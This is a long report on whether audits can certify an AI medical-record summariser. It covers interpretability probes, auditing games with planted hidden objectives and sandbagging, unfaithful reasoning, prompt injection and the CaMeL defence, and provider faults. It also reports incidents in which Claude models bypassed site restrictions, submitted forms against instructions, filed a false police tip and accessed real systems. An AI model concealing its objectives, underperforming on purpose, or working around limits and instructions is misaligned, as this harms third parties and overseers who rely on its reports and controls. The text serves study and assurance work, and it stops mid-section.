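A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In the models used in *Grounding Probes* (2026), each list has between 2,048 and 5,120 numbers. The activations depend on the input, while the model's weights stay the same from one record to the next. Anyone who runs the model can save all the activations, but they come without labels.

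The simplest way to read them is a linear probe, a formula that turns activations into a score for one property. *Grounding Probes* uses one to detect unsupported answers. A second model, the observer, reads the source, the question and the answer. The probe takes the activations at one layer, keeps only those for the answer's tokens, and averages them into a single list h. It then computes

probability that the answer is unsupported = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

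where w is a list of weights, one for each activation, and b is a constant. Researchers choose w and b by fitting the formula to answers already labelled as supported or unsupported.

Suppose the summary says "has diabetes now", which is three tokens, and the observer has only three activations per token:

| Token | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Activation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| has | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.4 |
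| diabetes | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| now | 0.4 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| Average (h) | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |

If w = (1, 2, −1) and b = −1.5, then w·h + b = 0.4 + 2.4 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.5, and the probability is 82%. The real calculation takes under half a millisecond once the observer has read the text.

A vendor that rents its model could use this method, because the observer can be any open model. But the probe then reads the observer's activations, so it acts as another judge of the output and doesn't show how the rented model produced it. A probe also learns anything that correlates with its labels. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) checks clinical summaries by measuring how strongly a model draws on each part of the source. It tests the method against labels from Claude Opus 4.6, so repeating Opus's mistakes raises the method's score. With one general-purpose model, only one way of combining the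 measurements did meaningfully better than chance.

A probe tests for a property that researchers chose beforehand. A sparse autoencoder instead rewrites each activation list as a sum of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary, and researchers label the features by looking at the texts that activate them. Circuit tracing estimates how much each feature contributed to a particular output.

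Newer methods describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one model to write a description of a list of activations and another to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions. The rebuilt lists captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

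In one example, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and asked it to use a calculator tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question. Circuit tracing supported this. A feature for "ends in 91" was active on the original problem and outweighed the "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. A test of outputs would mark 491 as correct. A medical summariser that reported the result it expected instead of a surprising lab result would also be right most of the time, but an auditor would want to know about this behaviour before it caused an error.

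However, the descriptions also make false claims about the text at a substantial rate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for themes, which are more reliable than details. Whether a patient or the patient's mother has diabetes is a detail, so the descriptions are less reliable on that point.

Activation oracles, which are models trained to answer specific questions about another model's activations, have similar trouble. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

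### Audits with a planted secret

Nobody knows for certain why an ordinary model does what it does, so researchers test their methods on models in which they have planted a known behavior. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its hidden objective. Its makers had trained it on documents about a made-up study listing 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit most of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Some of the biases were harmless, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but one was against telling people to see a doctor.

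Three of the four teams found the objective (*AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success at this task had depended crucially on access to the training data, which an insurer's auditor is unlikely to get. Their own auditing agents, given the written descriptions, could identify the objective without that data.

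One model is too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways, and trained each model not to disclose its behaviour. The behaviours included flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses at the behaviour and counted as a success if any guess was right.

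With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second model write many varied openings, which the target model continued as plain text. This tool didn't read any activations. Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although on one model they raised detection of one behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Adding a pattern for "honesty" to the activations reduced success to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have.

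The scoring is generous, since nine wrong guesses carry no penalty. An insurer would be unlikely to rehire an auditor who sent it ten allegations, at least nine of them false.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own planted behaviour. With it, the agent succeeded on 59% of runs on the same 56 models. They put the next-best method at 53%, but AuditBench now gives 58.0% for its best tool, so the real lead may be small. They also acknowledge a high rate of false positives. On two models trained to underperform deliberately, 33.0% of the responses described some such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of the responses from models without it. If 1 model in 10 had this fault, a single response describing it would raise the probability from 10% to only

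(0.1 × 0.330) / (0.1 × 0.330 + 0.9 × 0.158) = 19%

Asking many times and comparing the rate with that of clean models would work better, provided the auditor had clean models that were similar enough.

Marks and colleagues' game included no innocent models, so it could not measure false alarms. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included three. Its auditors initially classified only one of five models correctly and accused all three innocent ones.

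Audits also work best on models that readily disclose the secret. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditing agent found it by prompting. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) separated disclosure from detection by controlling what the models said about themselves. They trained 720 small models to follow known rules for making decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it. An agent saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict others.

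When the models had learned to explain their rules truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanations were missing or false, gradient-based methods, which estimate how much a small change to each input would shift the answer, improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that many of the internal readings mainly reflected which facts the model had read, while the gradients reflected which ones it had used. An auditor of the medical assistant would need to know which facts it had used, because an assistant can register a penicillin allergy and still leave it out.

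### Behaviour that nobody planted

The insurer's problem is ordinary misreading, and the tools have performed worse on that. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong et al., 2026) collected unexpected model behaviours, mostly in responses to real users' prompts. An AI investigator then edited each prompt, sampled new responses and measured whether the behaviour changed.

For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", which didn't match how the code used them. When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so the original names had evidently caused it.

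Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI agent the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use sparse autoencoders, activation oracles or written descriptions of activations. None of these tools improved the predictions for either of the two target models, whichever of the three predicting models was used. The tools usually detected the behaviour and the feature that the edit targeted, but almost never the link between them. The written descriptions explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

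This result counts against using such tools to predict behaviour on untested records, as the insurer wants to do. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted behaviours are easier to find because they involve something out of place, such as a concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is already in the prompt, among everything else the model read. Better tools may still be possible, because Karvonen and colleagues tested only methods that read activations and did not let the agents alter them.

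The editing method itself may be more useful to the vendor. A full investigation costs about $1 to $2 and requires only sending prompts, so it works on a rented model. The vendor could change "mother diabetic, patient not" to "patient not diabetic; mother is", produce 30 summaries from each version, and count the invented diagnoses. It could also delete the page on allergies and check whether the summary still includes a statement that there are none. If so, that statement did not depend on the page. These tests provide evidence for the process claim, but they cover only the edits someone thought to try.

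### What models write about their own reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it would be the easiest way to learn how a model produced a summary, if the text matched what drives the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested this on 12 open models with 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then with various hints pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the answer a hint suggested, Young checked whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

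This happened in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found an acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, with a range from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. A second procedure, which combined keyword rules with a panel of three other models, put the overall figure at 82.6%. The two also disagreed about which hints the models tend to leave out:

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
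|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion is the second least acknowledged hint in one column and the most acknowledged in the other. This may be partly because a model can mention the professor's opinion without saying it relied on it. Earlier work that Young cites found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A vendor that quotes a "faithfulness rate" for its model's reasoning should therefore say who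 judged it and how.

In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts contained acknowledgements, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. An auditor who sees only the final answers would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

A model's reasoning can also hide a departure from the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied models asked to stay faithful to supplied documents. When GPT-4o, an older model, failed to do so, its reasoning most often covered the document's structure and never showed that the model had overridden the document. A claims handler reading such reasoning would have no reason to doubt the summary.

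A model can also explain itself when asked. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has models edit an input so that their own answer should change, then checks whether the answer changes. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87. Young found almost no relation between models' size and how often they acknowledge hints, so a model that is good at one kind of self-explanation isn't necessarily good at the other.

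To test whether a model can report on its own activations, some researchers add the pattern for a concept to them and ask the model whether it notices anything unusual. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), two open models reported nothing unusual in 80 trials without an added pattern, but they often named the wrong concept when a pattern was added. At one setting, the added pattern also led one of these models to report a feeling of having hands 29% of the time.

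Self-reports would be especially valuable if a model had information about itself that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues tested this by training two models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, and then training each on the same data about the other. At least for these two small models, the outsider's predictions were as good as the model's self-reports.

### Can an audit show that something is absent?

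Insurers mostly want assurance that a model lacks certain faults, such as a hidden tendency to leave out some diagnoses. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that current lines of research will produce highly reliable methods for checking the safety of superintelligent systems. He argues that the methods make errors, that researchers have no ground truth to compare them with, and that the absence of a fault is hard to prove.

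For example, when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their method on a layer just before the middle of the model from the auditing game, it revealed references to reward-model biases. When they trained it on a layer two-thirds of the way through, those references disappeared, although some of the individual biases still showed up. An auditor who had chosen the later layer could have honestly reported no sign of the objective.

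The best reply is that the insurer needs a probability rather than proof of absence, and experiments with planted behaviours provide the ground truth to estimate one. Output tests can't prove absence either, as Nanda also notes, so it would be unfair to demand perfection from interpretability alone. Amodei goes further, arguing that looking inside a model might eventually let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards), whereas today they can discover them only in practice.

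The reply is right about what insurers need, but the numbers are still poor. Suppose 1 model in 10 has a hidden fault, and an audit finds such faults 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a fault is

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%

To reduce it to 0.1%, the audit would have to find more than 99% of faults. Repeating the same audit may not help much, because the same method will often miss the same faults.

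The 58% figure may not apply to the vendor's model. In AuditBench, average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest training method to 22.2% for the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which method best resembles future frontier models. At 22.2%, a clean audit would lower the probability of a fault only from 10% to 8.0%. Until researchers can show that detection rates for planted faults also hold for natural ones, Nanda's case against high-confidence claims is the stronger one. Interpretability can still serve as one source of evidence among several, as Nanda proposes.

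### What an auditor could sign today

An auditor with access to the weights could sign a statement of which behaviours the audit looked for, which tools it used and for how long, and what it found in this model. The statement would also report how often the same procedure found those behaviours when someone had planted them in similar models, and how often it flagged clean ones. The auditor could add results from the editing experiments, for example that moving the word "mother" changed the diagnosis in 2 of 30 summaries. None of the experiments so far would justify signing "this model interprets medical records correctly".

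The statement should include the digest of the weights, so that the insurer knows which model the auditor examined. But the digest can't replace the examination, because it doesn't show whether the model confuses patients with their mothers. The digest is also the same for every record, whereas the activations behind the false diabetes diagnosis arose only while the model processed that claimant's record. To study those activations, the auditor would need the weights, the exact context, and either a recording of the activations or a second run that reproduces the mistake.

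## What happens to systems in use

An auditor's signed statement describes a system at the time of the audit. Afterwards, people with a stake in the result can write part of what the system reads, and the provider can change the software around the model. Either can make a true statement false without changing the digest of the weights.

### When data acts as an instruction

The assistant receives the vendor's instructions and the claimant's record as one sequence of tokens. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in text that it should treat only as data. The vendor might tell the assistant to list every illness in its summary, but the assistant could instead follow a request that somebody wrote into the record.

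Raghavan and Schneier credit the programmer Simon Willison with identifying this class of attack in 2022 and argue that its cause is structural. Well-designed database software sends a query and a customer's name separately, so the name can't change the query. A language model instead processes all tokens in the same way, and nothing marks some as having more authority than others. Developers can add labels around untrusted material or state which instructions take priority, but these are also text, and an attacker can imitate them. Developers also can't remove the model's ability to follow instructions in ordinary language, because that ability makes it useful. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that prompt injection "might be unsolvable in today's LLMs".

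They also point out that fixing hallucination would not be enough, because a model can interpret its input accurately and still do what an attacker wants. The effects can also persist. If the vendor's software builds each new summary on the previous one, a single sentence in a January letter could distort every summary for the rest of the year.

In their essay, Raghavan and Schneier ask whether the architecture permits integrity at all, but they also write that AI agents and integrity "aren't fundamentally opposed". They say a system can have any two of speed, intelligence and security. An insurer could easily give up speed, since a claim can wait an hour. But they say AI can't do the slow checking that security requires, and having doctors do it would cancel most of the savings.

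### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, puts the missing boundary outside the model. One model receives only the user's request and writes the steps as a short program. A second model reads the untrusted documents and returns values, such as a date or an address, but can't use any tools. Because the first model never receives the documents, text in them can change a value but can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software then runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against written policies.

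Suppose the insurer's staff ask the assistant to find the treating hospital in a record and email it a question. A policy could allow medical details to go only to addresses in the insurer's own directory. If the address in the record isn't in the directory, the software blocks the email, regardless of either model's output.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares this with sandboxing, which restricts what a program can do on a computer. A sandbox that permits email can't distinguish a proper message from one that leaks data, because it doesn't track where the contents came from. CaMeL also treats the language model as a black box, so a vendor could use it with a rented model. But its programs are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features of that language still prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. It proposes a simpler language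 built for security, with bounded loops and explicit conditions.

CaMeL modestly reduces an agent's usefulness. CaMeL's designers reported that, with its guarantees in place, it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks for AI agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and users may have to approve actions that the policies don't settle.

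This is a good answer to Raghavan and Schneier on actions, because a model that confuses data with instructions can still be part of a system whose actions obey fixed rules. But it doesn't protect the content of a summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes attacks that only make a summary differ from its source, because such attacks don't change which tools the system uses or where data goes.

The vendor can limit the damage by processing each record in a fresh context and giving the summarising model no tools. Text in a claimant's record could then affect only that claimant's summary, but the claimant is the person most likely to benefit from distorting it. The vendor could therefore offer good evidence that text in a record cannot make the assistant approve a payment, but not that it cannot distort the summary a claims handler relies on to approve one.

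### Updates and faults at the provider

A system can also get worse without an attacker. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The share of generated programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version added formatting marks around the code. This second change would have broken any product that ran the code automatically, though it doesn't show that the model had become worse at programming.

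Those were different versions of a model, but the faults in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) were in the software and hardware that served the models. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. The routing tended to send a user back to the same server, so the bad answers clustered among certain users.

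The other two faults disrupted token selection on one type of chip. One occasionally made very unlikely tokens probable, so an English answer might contain Thai characters. The other sometimes excluded the most probable token. A claims handler would notice Thai in a summary, but a missing "not" would look like normal text.

The same model was also more reliable through some suppliers than others. On Amazon's cloud service, misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it stayed below 0.0004%. The faults in token choice didn't affect either service. A vendor that tested the model through one supplier and then switched to another would have had test results for a service it no longer used.

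Anthropic admits its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations that had gone wrong. Customer spot checks might not have helped much either. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, a doctor who checked 100 random summaries would have had a 45% chance (0.992¹⁰⁰) of seeing none from the wrong servers.

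Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. The following spring, users complained again, this time about Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added an instruction to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more.

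The length limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers later removed instructions one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. In a medical summariser, a similar instruction could easily cause omissions. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for staff to reproduce.

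The changes affected customers who used Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not those who used the models directly through its API. A vendor would need to know which of the two its product depended on.

Outsiders with good logs could measure the decline. InfoQ (2026) describes Stella Laurenzo's audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the model had shifted from studying code first to editing it first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms she reported fit it closely. The insurer could run a similar audit without access to the weights if it kept every record and summary.

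However, the insurer would need a lot of summaries. Suppose an update doubles the assistant's error rate from 1% to 2%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the insurer would need doctors to check about 2,300 summaries from before the update and 2,300 from after it. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly 1,150 hours of work. By the time the doctors finished, the developer might well have updated the system again.

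The proofs of execution described earlier would have caught only some of these faults. When a fault in the chip's software changes the output token, the output no longer follows from the weights, so a proof should fail. A proof would still have passed with the length limit in place, because the correct weights processed exactly the instructions Anthropic had given them. An insurer that received a digest of the instructions would at least have known that they had changed, and could have asked for a new test.

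### Claude on real websites

Software faults produce bad answers, but an agent with internet access can also act on other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes Claude models running commands on an outside server, submitting forms they should not have, and getting around restrictions on data and limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. None of the cases involved customers, so they don't measure how often Claude does such things in ordinary use.

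The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the behaviours were forms of "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't finish a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one test, an unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form.

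Another case is closer to a failure of interpretation. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission of a form. The instruction was clear, but the model submitted the form several times because it treated the final page as one that led to another confirmation page.

The false police tip came from the same model. On July 18, 2026, Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page did not describe a suspect. Search Engine Journal reports that the instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but not submitting forms.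 Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

The tip would have passed a check against those written rules because no rule prohibited it. Koomullil's proofs let through a third of the planted unsafe actions for the same reason. People would have considered it obvious that a test shouldn't send invented evidence to the police.

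The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia*, Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and nine more to report it, a total delay of 81 days.

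Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials said, on the day Anthropic published its account, that they now required AI companies to notify affected parties. That rule could shorten the nine days but not the 72. The police couldn't have shortened the 72 days either, because nothing in the tip, which they had in their records all along, showed that an AI system had written it.

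### How soon failures come to light

On July 23, Anthropic began the transcript review that uncovered most of the October cases. It followed a more serious problem, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding with a testing partner, which left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found three such incidents, the earliest from April.

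Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed an incident from January, because it left out a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

The delays in Anthropic's published accounts vary widely:

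| Failure | Started | Found or fixed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length limit in Claude Code | April 16, 2026 | Reverted April 20 | 4 days |
| Claude Code bug that discarded reasoning | March 26, 2026 | Fixed April 10 | 15 days |
| Misrouted requests | August 5, 2025 | First fix September 4 | 30 days |
| Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | March 4, 2026 | Reverted April 7 | 34 days |
| False police tip | July 18, 2026 | Found September 28 | 72 days |
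| Unauthorised access by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Found in August | About 7 months |

Users complained during the first four failures. Programmers can often tell when a coding tool gets worse because they work with its output all day. Anthropic found the last two failures only because it searched old transcripts. A wrong medical summary is more like the police tip, since the claims handler sees a plausible page and has no reason to look for a mistake.

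The table probably makes detection look faster than it is, because it can't include failures that nobody has found. An expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents that they haven't detected or disclosed. The January incident shows that a careful search can miss one.

After finding that incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small test. A method that catches only 47% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew about these four when it designed the search.

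### Why a count of failures gives no rate

Public collections such as the AI Incident Database gather reports of harm from AI systems, many of them from news stories. These reports are useful for learning what can go wrong, and an insurer could use them to decide what to test, but they can't be used to estimate how often failures happen.

Let R be the number of reported failures, N the number of times people used the system, and d the share of failures that somebody notices and reports. The failure rate is then approximately

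p = R / (N × d)

An incident database supplies only R. If it contains 12 reports about a medical summariser, the error rate could be any of these:

| Summaries written | Share of errors reported | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 2.4% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 0.12% |
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 0.024% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 0.0012% |

The highest rate is 2,000 times the lowest. If the number of reports doubled the next year, the assistant might have become worse, or twice as many insurers might have bought it.

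The share of errors reported also depends on whom they harm. A claimant who loses a payment because of an invented diagnosis may appeal, which may expose the error, but one who is overpaid because the summary left out an illness has no reason to mention it. The insurer would therefore hear least about the errors that cost it money, and complaints would make the assistant look biased against claimants even if it made both kinds of error equally often.

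Anthropic's October account gives even fewer figures. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that the account omits both the number of incidents and the number of transcripts reviewed. Anthropic also says its new blocking software stops every case it described, but it already knew about those cases.

A usage count helps only if it counts the relevant uses. Four incidents in the wider search's 481 million transcripts give a rate of about 1 in 120 million, but in many of those transcripts the model couldn't have reached the internet. The first search covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed the model could have reached it. Three incidents in those 141,000 transcripts give a rate of 1 in 47,000, about 2,500 times as high. Neither rate applies to customers, because the models in those tests ran without the safeguards that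 Anthropic adds to its released products.

A vendor's usage logs solve part of this problem because they give N exactly and preserve real records, including the badly scanned and contradictory ones that a test set might lack. But the logs don't mark which summaries were wrong. If a log contains no complaints, the assistant could have made few errors, or nobody could have checked its summaries against the records.

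The remedy is to have doctors check a random sample of summaries from the log, including ones that nobody questioned. This gives an estimate of the system's error rate in use. The insurer holds both the records and the summaries, so it can arrange the check without the developer's help.

Two doctors working separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a batch of summaries and the other finds 10, with 8 in common, so that together they have found 14 different errors. The second doctor found 8 of the first doctor's 12, or two-thirds, so the second doctor's 10 errors are probably about two-thirds of the total, which would be 15. This suggests that both missed one error. The estimate is too low if some errors are hard for any doctor to spot, such as an omission that can be found only by comparing two letters 90 pages apart.

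## What audits and standards certify today

The insurer could ask an accounting firm to turn its doctors' findings into a signed opinion that the summaries are faithful. Accountants already sign opinions on many things besides financial statements, such as companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Internationally, they follow ISAE 3000, a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board. In the US, most follow the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Both require an accountant to turn down the job unless certain conditions hold.

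### What an accountant needs before signing

The most important condition here is suitable criteria, the benchmarks against which the accountant measures the subject. ISAE 3000 lists five qualities that make criteria suitable: relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability. The AICPA lists four: relevance, objectivity, measurability and completeness. The lists differ less than their wording suggests. Under ISAE 3000, criteria are reliable if different practitioners using them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results, which is roughly what the AICPA means by measurable. Criteria are complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the decisions of the people relying on the report. Those people must also be able to see the criteria.

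The accountant must also expect to obtain enough evidence of good enough quality. Accountants can't interpret medical records, but both sets of standards let them use an expert's work if they still take responsibility for the opinion. Having doctors check a random sample of last quarter's summaries would provide good evidence about that quarter's summaries as a whole, so the criteria are a harder problem than the evidence.

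### Is "the summaries are faithful" auditable?

Faithfulness is clearly relevant to the insurer. Whether it is measurable depends on how often two doctors agree. Suppose two of them separately check the same 500 summaries:

| | Second doctor finds an error | Second doctor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **First doctor finds an error** | 5 | 10 |
| **First doctor finds none** | 10 | 475 |

They agree on 480 of the 500, or 96%, which sounds excellent. But each doctor flags only 3% of summaries, so they would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.2% even if they flagged summaries at random. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

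κ = (0.960 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942) = 0.31

Both doctors would report an error rate of 3%, yet they disagree about 20 of the 25 summaries that either flagged. Neither standard sets a minimum for kappa, but I doubt a careful accountant would call their results reasonably consistent.

The vendor could switch to a narrower criterion that any two checkers would agree about, such as "the summary names every drug on the record's coded allergy list". But this wouldn't fully measure faithfulness, because the insurer's decisions also depend on diagnoses, dates and treatments. The vendor would have to narrow its claim from faithfulness to allergies, and the accountant's opinion would cover only that narrower claim.

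A written scoring guide is a more promising fix. It could define a serious error, give examples, and require that disagreements go to a third doctor. If kappa rose to about 0.8, an accountant might reasonably accept the guide as a criterion and would then report whether the summaries met it. The insurer would still have to decide whether the guide captures its own meaning of "faithful".

### Limited and reasonable assurance

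Accountants also distinguish between levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, and the accountant expresses it as a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the accountant does less work and reports only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. The AICPA calls the first type of engagement an examination and the second a review. It also has a third type, agreed-upon procedures, in which the accountant reports findings but gives no opinion.

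Suppose the doctors found 5 serious errors in 500 randomly chosen summaries, which puts the upper end of the 95% confidence interval at 2.3%. The three reports might read as follows:

| Engagement | What the accountant might sign |
|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | In our opinion, at least 97% of last quarter's summaries had no serious error under the attached guide |
| Limited assurance | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that fewer than 97% of last quarter's summaries met the guide |
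| Agreed-upon procedures | Doctors compared 500 randomly chosen summaries with the records, using the guide, and found 5 serious errors |

The insurer might learn the most from the last of the three, because it gives the sample size and the count. The limited-assurance sentence could be true after a doctor had looked at 20 summaries, although the accountant must do enough work to make the conclusion meaningful. None of the three covers next quarter's summaries.

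### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates

A vendor that receives such a request often sends a SOC 2 report. This is a reasonable-assurance report in which an accountant examines a company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

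"Processing integrity" comes closest to what the insurer wants. It requires processing to be complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, so as to meet objectives that the vendor writes. If the objective is to return a summary of every record within ten minutes, the accountant can test that without judging what the summaries say about diabetes. If the vendor has doctors check 50 summaries a month, the accountant would look for evidence that the checks took place, but wouldn't usually repeat them. Unless the vendor had promised a particular error rate, it could get a clean report in a year when the doctors kept finding mistakes.

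A vendor that rents its model can also leave the model developer's controls out of the examination. The rules treat the developer as a "subservice organisation" and allow this exclusion as long as the report discloses it. The insurer could then receive a clean opinion that covers the rest of the system but not the model that writes the summaries.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a standard for managing AI within an organisation. A company that wants a certificate has to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its procedures. One of the standard's controls requires the company to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. An outside auditor checks that the company has such a process and follows it, but the standard sets no limit on the systems' error rate. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly surveillance audits. The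 international rules for bodies that certify management systems forbid a company to put the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. A vendor may therefore advertise that its AI management is certified, but not that its assistant is.

Such a certificate is still useful, because a company with good change control is more likely to retest its assistant after an update. But a well-managed company can ship a bug. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and the misrouted requests and faulty token choices came that August. Those faults don't show that the certificate was wrong. AIUC-1, a newer standard with ties to insurance, does include tests of what AI agents produce.

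### The EU AI Act

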